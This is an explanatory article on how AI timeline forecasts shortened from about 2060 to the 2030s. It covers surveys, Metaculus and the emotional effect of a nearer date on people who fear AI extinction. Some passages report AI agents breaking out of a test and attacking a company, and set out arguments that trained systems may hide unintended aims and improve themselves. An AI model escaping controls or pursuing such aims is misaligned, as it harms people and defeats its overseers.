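# Short AI timelines and the expectation of doom: what a closer date does to people who already fear existential risk

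## What AI timelines are and how they moved from about 2060 to the 2030s

An AI timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something close to it, will arrive. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Forecasters use more exact definitions, and they disagree about dates partly because those definitions differ a good deal. People have short timelines if they put a large share of the probability within roughly the next ten years.

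Between about 2022 and 2026, many forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved from around 2060 to the 2030s. The change mattered most to people who already thought AGI posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They had feared something that might happen late in their lives or after their deaths, and now they had to think about it happening in the next decade.

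Most of this worry arose in two overlapping communities. The rationalist community is a loose network around LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early argument about AI and extinction took place. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can, and part of it works on existential risk. People in both communities informally use P(doom) to mean someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The number means very little without a date and a definition of catastrophe, because one person's 10% may be the chance that everyone is dead by 2040, while another's is the chance that humanity ever permanently loses control of its future.

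P(doom) also combines the chance that AGI arrives by some date with the conditional risk, which is the chance of catastrophe once AGI exists. A timeline covers only arrival, so someone can bring their AGI date forward by twenty years without changing their mind about how dangerous AGI would be. Whether a forecast is true is a separate question from why people believe it or how believing it affects them. A forecast of AGI by 2032 could be right even if many people believe it for bad reasons.

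### What a median leaves out

Forecasters usually summarise a timeline by its median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose that Ana and Ben both have a median of 2040. Ana gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 95% by 2050. Ben gives it 30% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and only 65% by 2100, because he suspects that the present approach will either work soon or fail. Ben thinks AGI by 2030 is six times as likely as Ana does, and he also thinks it much more likely that AGI won't arrive this century. Someone who saw only their medians would miss both differences, and so couldn't tell why Ben might be lying awake worrying.

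Real distributions are wide too. On 9 August 2025, the median forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, was July 2032, with 1,741 people taking part. The forecast put a quarter of the probability before November 2027 and another quarter after December 2041, so a frightened reader and a relaxed one could both cite it.

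Individual views within a group can also be far from the group's median. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, plotted individual answers to its 2023 survey as lines, which spread widely around the line for the combined answers.

### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts has run that survey four times since 2016, which makes it the best record of how opinion in the field has moved. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge feasibility rather than adoption. This definition sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. A second question is when machines could do every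 occupation better and more cheaply than people.

The years below are those in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey fielded | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for "every task" barely moved for six years, then moved twelve years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third rounds, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also widened its pool from two academic venues to six, so the two rounds aren't perfectly comparable. The 2023 forecast still covered a wide range. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The latest round brought the date forward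 by another five years, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

The starting point of 2060 was somewhat late. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The survey's definition only required it to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which explains some of the difference. Still, the survey suggests that experts did not always put AGI half a century away before chatbots arrived.

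The column for occupations is harder to explain. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every job. Yet the latest round puts the date for tasks at 2042 and the date for occupations at 2098, 56 years later. Someone wondering whether this will happen in their lifetime could get opposite answers from the same survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the two dates moved in opposite directions. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest round, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

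In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in both communities, suggests that many respondents had no settled view and produced one on the spot. He checked the 2016 and 2022 surveys against what had since happened. The researchers surveyed had also dated 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. The 2016 panel did well, with six milestones arriving earlier than predicted and six later. The 2022 panel did badly, with nine arriving early and none late, and eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% confidence range. That panel expected a poker program to beat a World Series champion in 2027, but one had already done so in 2019.

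Alexander's explanation borrows from Platt's Law, a joke named after Charles Platt, who noticed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to land about thirty years after they are made. Thirty years sounds hard but possible, and nobody will be around to hold the forecaster to it. By his count, the typical milestone date moved three years later over the six years between surveys, which is halfway between keeping the same date and always predicting the same number of years ahead. If he is right, the first survey's 2061 date was less informative than its precision suggests, and some of the later fall would come from researchers thinking hard about the question for the first time.

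The sample may also be unrepresentative. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 answers, about 10%, of which it kept 1,580. People who already care about AI risk may be more likely to answer, though AI Impacts checked for this in the 2023 round and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. It also thinks its latest sample underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to in the venues it draws on. Portfolio gives no separate dates for these researchers, so the published numbers don't show whether underweighting them makes the overall forecast too early or too late.

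### Forecasters, and the spring of 2022

Researchers know the technology, but few of them practise forecasting. Metaculus users do, forecasting thousands of questions and winning or losing points on the results. According to Alexander, the site's headline figure gave more weight to users with better records. Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI, and people who report its forecasts secondhand often mix them up.

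*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the easier of the two Metaculus questions, opened in January 2020. It requires a single system that can pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder question, on the "first general AI system", opened that August and requires expert-level answers on any subject, success in programming interviews and the assembly of a Lego set. Both also require the system to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, and to explain its choices to the judges. Both standards are lower than doing "every task better and more cheaply" than people. In late October 2025 the median forecast was October 2027 for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder one, so reports published in the same week could give the Metaculus forecast for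 AGI as either 2027 or 2033, depending on which question they used.

The forecast for the easier question started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. It then drifted back up to the 2040s. In April 2022 it fell to 2033 again within about a week, which *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a newsletter on forecasting, called the sharpest correction in the question's two years. This second fall came just after the release of the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's large language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper suggesting that developers had been training their models inefficiently.

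*Mantic Monday* doubted that this was enough to halve the remaining time from twenty years to ten, because it counted four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade. In comments that Alexander collected, some forecasters replied that PaLM had removed an important uncertainty by showing that models kept improving as companies spent more on computing power, with no ceiling in sight. One of the site's top hundred forecasters thought the crowd had simply been wrong before. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, argued more generally that dramatic news prompts people to rethink forecasts they haven't touched for a year or two, so the timing of a change is weak evidence of its cause. *Mantic Monday* also wondered whether the alarm then spreading on LessWrong had played a part. The crowd's forecast ended up back where it had been in 2020, and Alexander could find almost no reason why it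 had moved away in between.

Forecasts from explicit models also moved closer. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, estimated when someone would be willing to pay for enough computing power to train a system comparable to the human brain. Her result for transformative AI, which Alexander summarizes as AI that can do everything as well as humans, was 2052. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040, partly because the GPT models had impressed her more than she expected and partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI.

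In 2022, the same year the Metaculus forecast fell, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much later dates. Its participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Its question on general AI resembled the harder Metaculus question, requiring a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and show high competence across diverse fields. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the domain experts' was 2046, while Metaculus users were then giving the late 2020s or early 2030s. People with good records on short-range questions differed by almost thirty years on this one, so a good record on elections and wars is probably little help in judging whose date is right.

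### Where the dates stood in 2026

Saved copies of the Metaculus questions show how the forecasts have changed since. The last row comes from the site's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, April 2022 | 2033 | |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
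| Anthony, October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Longterm Wiki, March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later in the eleven months after August 2025. It has been about two years away at every reading since December 2024, which looks like Platt's Law with a shorter interval. But the question resolves only when a single system has met all of the criteria, and as early as 2022 a forecaster was less worried about whether an AI could pass the tests than about whether anyone would run them on one. The later date may therefore reflect doubt about the testing as much as doubt about AI. The forecast for the harder question stayed within a year of where it had been, in 2032 or 2033.

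Other groups still expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, surveyed its standing panel in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (half of 80%), and the date by which they would give it a 50% chance is somewhat later.

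The wording also matters, because a forecast of what a panel will agree on depends on the forecaster's view of the other panelists as well as of AI. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed how it reported a result from an earlier question after a critic who writes as titotal objected. The result had appeared to be a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute now reports that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which is a reason to treat the 2050 figure as tentative.

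"From 2060 to the 2030s" is a fair summary of the general direction, but it combines forecasts from different groups answering different questions. The AI researchers' forecast moved from 2061 to 2042. The forecast on Metaculus's easier question, which sets a bar well below what most people mean by AGI, moved from 2055 to 2028. The forecast on its harder question has been in the early 2030s for at least a year. The superforecasters of 2022 and those of 2026 answered different questions, and the later group's date is still in the 2040s.

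More recent polling gives earlier dates but is weaker evidence. Between 1 and 9 October 2026 the outlet Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported the results in Romanian. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% thought that it would need a fundamental breakthrough. An online poll of about a hundred people can't overturn a survey fifteen times its size, but the answers show how broadly some researchers now use the term.

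The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* and the best-known short-timeline forecasts, revised its forecast again in November 2026. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes the update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The mood among insiders had shifted by then. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a Berkeley conference of a few hundred AI researchers, company executives, activists and politicians in autumn 2026. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said there that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". Her remark fits the surveys, as a panel with a median around 2050 now counts as the slow camp. A session on AI systems that build better AI systems opened with a scenario that began in early 2027, about three months away.

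## Why a closer date makes the same danger feel different

Someone who has believed for years that AGI has a 10% chance of ending humanity may become much more frightened when they start to expect it in 2032 instead of 2060, even if they still put the chance at 10%. Part of the added fear reflects a real increase in risk over the next ten years. The rest has more to do with how people imagine the future and who they imagine living in it.

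### The arithmetic

The numbers in this example are invented. Carla thinks that if AGI arrives, there is a 10% chance it will soon kill everyone, and she doesn't change this estimate. At first she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and a 65% chance within fifty. After reading about recent progress, she raises these to 60% and 95%. Multiplying each chance of arrival by 10% gives her estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

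| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within ten years | 10% | 60% |
| Catastrophe within ten years | 1% | 6% |
| AGI within fifty years | 65% | 95% |
| Catastrophe within fifty years | 6.5% | 9.5% |

Carla's ten-year risk is now six times what it was, but her fifty-year risk has risen by less than half. The change is mostly in the timing. About 15% of her fifty-year risk used to fall in the first ten years, and now about 63% does. Her risk for the following forty years has dropped from 5.5% to 3.5%, because she thinks AGI will probably have arrived by then and we will already have either died or survived. If she only quotes a P(doom) with no date, the number will hardly change, and her friends may not understand why she is suddenly so upset.

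People who die earlier also lose more years of life. Suppose that Carla would otherwise live another fifty years, and that catastrophes in the first ten years come at year five on average and later ones at year thirty. The closer date then more than doubles her expected loss, from about 1.55 years of life to 3.4. Her father expects to live ten more years. His risk rises sixfold, but his expected loss rises only from about two and a half weeks to just under four months. The closer date therefore adds much more to Carla's expected loss than to his, even though his risk grows by a larger factor.

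Conditional risk may not stay fixed either, because safety research and legislation take years. If an early arrival left so little time for both that Carla's conditional risk were 15%, her ten-year risk would be 9% and her fifty-year risk about 14%, so the fifty-year risk would also have more than doubled. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* makes this argument. It is a personal essay that someone who works at an AI safety organisation wrote after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The author used to think that politicians and the public would react once the danger became obvious, and would have five to ten years to do so. The author now takes timelines of six months to two years seriously, and on those timelines the same reaction could come too late. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate how much the risk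 rises, and Carla's 15% is only a guess.

### Why a near date is harder to ignore

Few people feel exactly six times worse about a 6% risk than about a 1% risk, so arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Construal level theory, from psychology, offers another part. According to the theory, people picture distant events abstractly and near events concretely, with particular people and places in them. Someone who expects human extinction in 2060 would then think mostly about the species, while someone who expects it in 2032 would think about their mortgage and their child's schooling.

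One woman's story fits the theory well. A marketing and web writer, she had vaguely heard that AI might cause human extinction but thought it was too far off to worry about. Then she tried ChatGPT, began to fear for her job, and read up on the subject at around the time that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. Before long she was spending every free moment looking up the timelines and P(doom) of anyone who sounded credible, which she compared to getting diagnoses from about thirty doctors. Besides seeing the date move closer, she had come across several confident pessimists for the first time, so her estimate of the danger itself probably rose as well.

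Vivid detail may matter more than the date. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its author read Yudkowsky's list in 2022 of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, found it intellectually convincing, and did little about it. Timelines shortened over the next four years, but the danger didn't feel real to the author until some AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a company. A detailed scenario can have a similar effect. A parent in the EA movement cried while reading *AI 2027*, but was also grateful that it made the future concrete. A near date makes the details easier to fill in, but a real incident or a detailed scenario can supply them whatever the date is. The effect of distance therefore can't be separated from the effect of vividness in these accounts.

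A closer date also changes who the victims would be. In 2060, many of them would be people who haven't been born yet. The same parent thinks the worst thing about AI risk is the possible loss of everything valuable in an immense future, but the parent's feelings are mostly about one small boy who might not reach adulthood. The parent had recently been very upset to learn that a friend's spouse had a diagnosis with a 1% chance of death, yet wasn't confident that humanity had even a 99% chance of surviving transformative AI. Carla faced a 1% risk over ten years before her timeline moved. Many people would find a number like that upsetting if a doctor gave it for someone in their family, but easy to ignore in a forecast about the species.

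A closer date can also make the good outcomes feel more real. A friend told the parent that AI should lengthen the boy's life on average, because it could add so many years if things went well. The parent found this surprisingly reassuring. Someone whose child has cancer might care more about medical breakthroughs arriving soon than about any other good outcome.

A closer date also disrupts people's plans. In Carla's example, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 6%, but the 60% chance of AGI in that time is what undermines a career plan or a pension. One person in the EA movement found ordinary decisions hard because they could no longer picture the options, such as what being a parent would be like at each stage of a child's life. The content writer had trouble making herself save money or look for a job she liked. Thinking that the world of 2035 might be unrecognisable is enough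 to cause this problem, even in someone who isn't sure of doom, and many people who dismiss the extinction risk think so too.

People also say that a sudden revision hurts more than a gradual one. This seems likely, since someone whose timeline shortens by a year every year has time to get used to it. There is little direct evidence, though it includes a secondhand report of one person who had low mood and depression for a couple of months when AI progress was faster than they expected. We don't know how the same person would have reacted to the same news spread over five years.

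### Spring 2022

The best-documented case of a sudden change in mood is from April 2022, when the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI fell to 2033 within about a week. The order of events differed slightly from the account people often give, in which new models came first, then shorter timelines, then despair.

On 1 April, before the forecast fell, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

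Yudkowsky defined dignity mathematically, as a gain in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling adds one bit of dignity. Moving the chance from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, and so does moving it from 50% to 67%. Measured in percentage points, the first improvement looks hardly worth the effort, and people who think the chance is that low may give up. On Yudkowsky's scale, they can still achieve as much as anyone else. The post was bleak, but he meant this part to keep people working.

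He also meant it to keep them honest. He warned against assuming that an unlikely plan would succeed just because everyone was doomed otherwise, since people who do this once tend to do it again and soon end up planning for a world that doesn't exist. He thought such plans usually did harm. He said he had partly burned himself out when the chances looked closer to even, and was now trying a little less hard.

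Some readers couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky was serious, because the post appeared on April Fools' Day. It ends with an imaginary reader asking if it is all a joke. Yudkowsky first says yes, then tells the reader to work out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with his approval, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. The colleague also said that not everyone at MIRI was so pessimistic, and guessed that Yudkowsky had written the post because he had become gloomier over several years and was less sure what to do about it. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in November 2021.

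The post was mainly about conditional risk. It said that people would probably fail to make AGI safe whenever it came, although it assumed there wasn't much time. The Metaculus forecast was about when AGI would arrive. Readers got both pieces of bad news within a fortnight, and anyone who multiplied the two would have become much more worried than either one justified alone.

Readers reacted to the post in very different ways. One said it had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health. Another was dismayed that it was so heavily upvoted, because they didn't think it would make anybody happier or more productive. Others took it as a reason to get to work. One concluded that nobody knew what to do, resolved to try to solve alignment, and set aside 14 to 17 April to think about it. Another decided that they couldn't leave the problem to the experts. A few wanted desperate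 measures. One suggested giving a researcher stimulants while a colleague controlled an electrode wired to the pleasure centres of the researcher's brain, the kind of scheme the post had warned against.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He still rejected Yudkowsky's "dignity" framing because he found it "demotivating and depressing" and didn't expect it to help him improve those odds. In card games, a player's outs are the cards that could still win a losing hand. Someone playing to their outs will probably still lose, but they are thinking about how they might win. Ladish and Yudkowsky could agree on every probability and still disagree about which way of thinking would help a frightened person do more work.

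The falling forecast then added to the alarm. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a forum thread from that April, counted about 60 new forecasters on the question in a few days, an increase of around 20%, and guessed that the new models and the panic on LessWrong had brought them in. If so, the alarm caused some of the fall, and people then read the fall as new evidence that they were right to be alarmed. Not everyone who was alarmed knew what the dates were. *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) describes a lot of worried talk that month without any figures, and says that ten to twenty years, five to ten, or even two to three would not have been a surprise.

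The same commenter pointed out that the forecast had been even earlier in November 2020. This counts against the idea that a close date is frightening in itself, since late 2020 should then have been at least as bad as April 2022. The difference may have been the speed of the fall, the new models, or a respected person saying in public that everyone was going to die. The timing of the fall is also uncertain. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a later post, thought that one of the Metaculus curves had turned downwards around December 2021, before any of the models that people usually credit for the fall.

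By the time of that later post, the forecast had been falling by about 16 years per calendar year, and someone calculated that at this rate AGI would arrive on Halloween 2023. AGI did not arrive then, but the calculation suggests how the falling forecast felt to people watching it. Each year of waiting seemed to use up more than a decade of the time left. Another commenter on the same post compared the news to a fire alarm, already "deafening" to some people, and badly wanted to shut it off. The next person to make a prediction in that discussion expected no AGI for at least ten years and thought the excitement would end like the dot-com boom.

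MIRI didn't give up. In its newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now its top priority. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a long time.

### How people describe living with it

People who hold similar views about timelines can feel very differently about them. The EA parent collected several friends' reactions. One compared the experience to crossing a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything is normal, but sometimes he looks down and the vertigo is overwhelming. He is cheerful by temperament, so he finds this disorienting and stressful rather than harrowing. Another friend sometimes cries when they have to think through what the future might look like. A woman with especially short timelines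 and a high expectation of doom stays calm by telling herself "we will win". Others feel isolated, either because nobody around them takes the danger seriously or because they sympathise with both sides and don't belong to either.

The parent recognises the glass bridge but tries not to look down for long, partly for fear of losing the ability to enjoy things and work. The parent still wants to know the probabilities, but thinks people have a duty to improve the world and can do so without feeling all of its sadness.

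Another parent, who has a two-year-old son and lectures on global catastrophes, replied that he thinks about the risk every day but isn't very bothered by it. His son was in intensive care as a newborn and had worse odds then. He thinks knowing about the danger has made him more grateful for their time together. A 21-year-old who was depressed about AI for a time worked hard on their mental health with meditation and coaching, and says they no longer feel anxious, even though they still think doom may be likely.

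In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, the author admits that before the incident they had put P(doom) at 5 to 15% to match a mood. They now think they were looking for a position they could tolerate emotionally. When the danger became real to them, they were scared and partly in denial, but also calmer, because they no longer had to reconcile an argument they accepted with a gut feeling that nothing like this could ever happen. They still expect the city they saw from their plane window to be there in fifty years.

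One advantage of a near date is that people can check it much sooner than a date like 2060. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written while *AI 2027* was getting a lot of attention, suggests that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did at the time of writing.

These accounts are good evidence that the reactions exist, but not of how common each one is, because people who were never troubled have little reason to write about it and others are too distressed to write.

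### An experiment with three dates

The accounts also can't show that the date caused the feelings, because the people in them were reading new arguments and watching new models come out at the same time. A randomised experiment can separate these influences, and in March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran one on 2,440 American adults. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, describes the design. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace people in many jobs, from software engineering to nursing. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and a control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal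 basic income.

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the groups, reading any of the three texts raised concern about unemployment but not support for policies. The university's article describes the increase as modest but gives no figure. It also says at one point that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which contradicts the abstract. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two of them would usually have detected a difference of around 0.16 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a very small effect but probably not a large one.

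Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible. A reader who thinks 2026 is absurd has no reason to be frightened by it, and the texts barely changed when people expected job losses to happen. The experiment therefore shows that an unexpected date in a short text doesn't alarm most Americans, but it is much weaker evidence about how people react once they believe the date.

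The people who panicked in April 2022 did believe the new forecast. They followed the forecasters, accepted most of the arguments, and already thought that AGI might kill them, so a closer date had immediate consequences for them. The experiment was also about jobs, which people can replace, rather than their lives. But someone who has worried about AI for ten years may be used to it and react less to a new date than a newcomer would. The experiment can't rule out either possibility.

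Studies also suggest that most of the public sees AI differently from people who already fear existential risk. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of Swedes, many respondents thought that machines able to do all types of jobs as well as humans were more than 20 years away. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports a study that showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI. The catastrophic accounts raised concern, but participants worried more about job loss, bias and disinformation. Construal level theory would predict this, but it may simply be that people are surer those harms are real.

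A better test for people who already fear existential risk would use dates they already find credible. Researchers could show half of a group of LessWrong readers the Metaculus forecast of 2032 for general AI, show the other half the expert panel's forecast of 2050, and measure their mood before and after. Both forecasts are real, so the study wouldn't need to deceive anyone.

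## The case that near-term catastrophe is likely enough to plan around

Not everyone who plans around a near-term AI catastrophe expects one. Some think everyone will almost certainly die if anybody uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Others put the chance at around 10% and think that is more than enough to act on. The two groups make mostly the same argument and can sound alike in public.

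### Near-certain doom and one chance in ten

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares are the best-known members of the near-certain group. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises their view, which is conditional and would apply even if superintelligence were fifty years away. Their main reason is that developers adjust a huge network until it behaves well in training, rather than writing down its aims, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue whichever aims it ended up with, and they think hardly any of the possible aims would let people survive.

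In July 2026, Soares wrote in comments on an open letter from AI company employees that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would be closed immediately. The blogger thezvi reprinted his comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The bridge comparison works even for readers who accept only the lower range, including the one-in-ten group, because few people would drive their family over a bridge with a 10% chance of collapsing. Engineers can study other bridges, including ones that fell down, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so both of Soares's ranges rest on judgement.

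Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thinks the risk from present models is low, as NDTV reported, and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. His figure allows for the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive by then. If he gave it even odds of arriving within the decade, his estimate of the risk if it did arrive would be above 20%, which is closer to Soares's estimate but still far from it.

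Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to giving catastrophe a fixed probability, which he compares to rolling a set of cosmic dice. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully people build AI and that the right choices could make it "very small". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei still wants the industry to slow down, so planning around catastrophe doesn't require a high P(doom).

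### Capabilities are rising fast

The argument starts from how quickly AI has improved. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that only four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, whereas now they write most of the code at the big AI companies.

The usual evidence is a chart from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it took the people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and it fails on some much shorter ones. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year.

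METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it's much harder to do this for choosing a good research direction.

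The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that took humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked. Outside that range the usual assumption held up fairly well, so the unevenness can't explain growth in horizons that were already longer than half an hour.

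Data from ordinary work may be a bigger problem for the chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that models can only manage far shorter tasks there. OpenAI's internal horizon, measured as the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail. His comparison is good evidence against reading the chart as a measure of how much of a job AI can do, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped.

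### AI is beginning to speed up AI research

If AI can do AI research, better systems will help people build still better ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and most forecasts of near-term catastrophe depend on it.

Anthropic wrote in a public risk report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

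METR then spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). One index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and very tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

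Worried readers took the result seriously. thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, read her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

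Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. The acceleration is also much easier to see when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the new pace look faster. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

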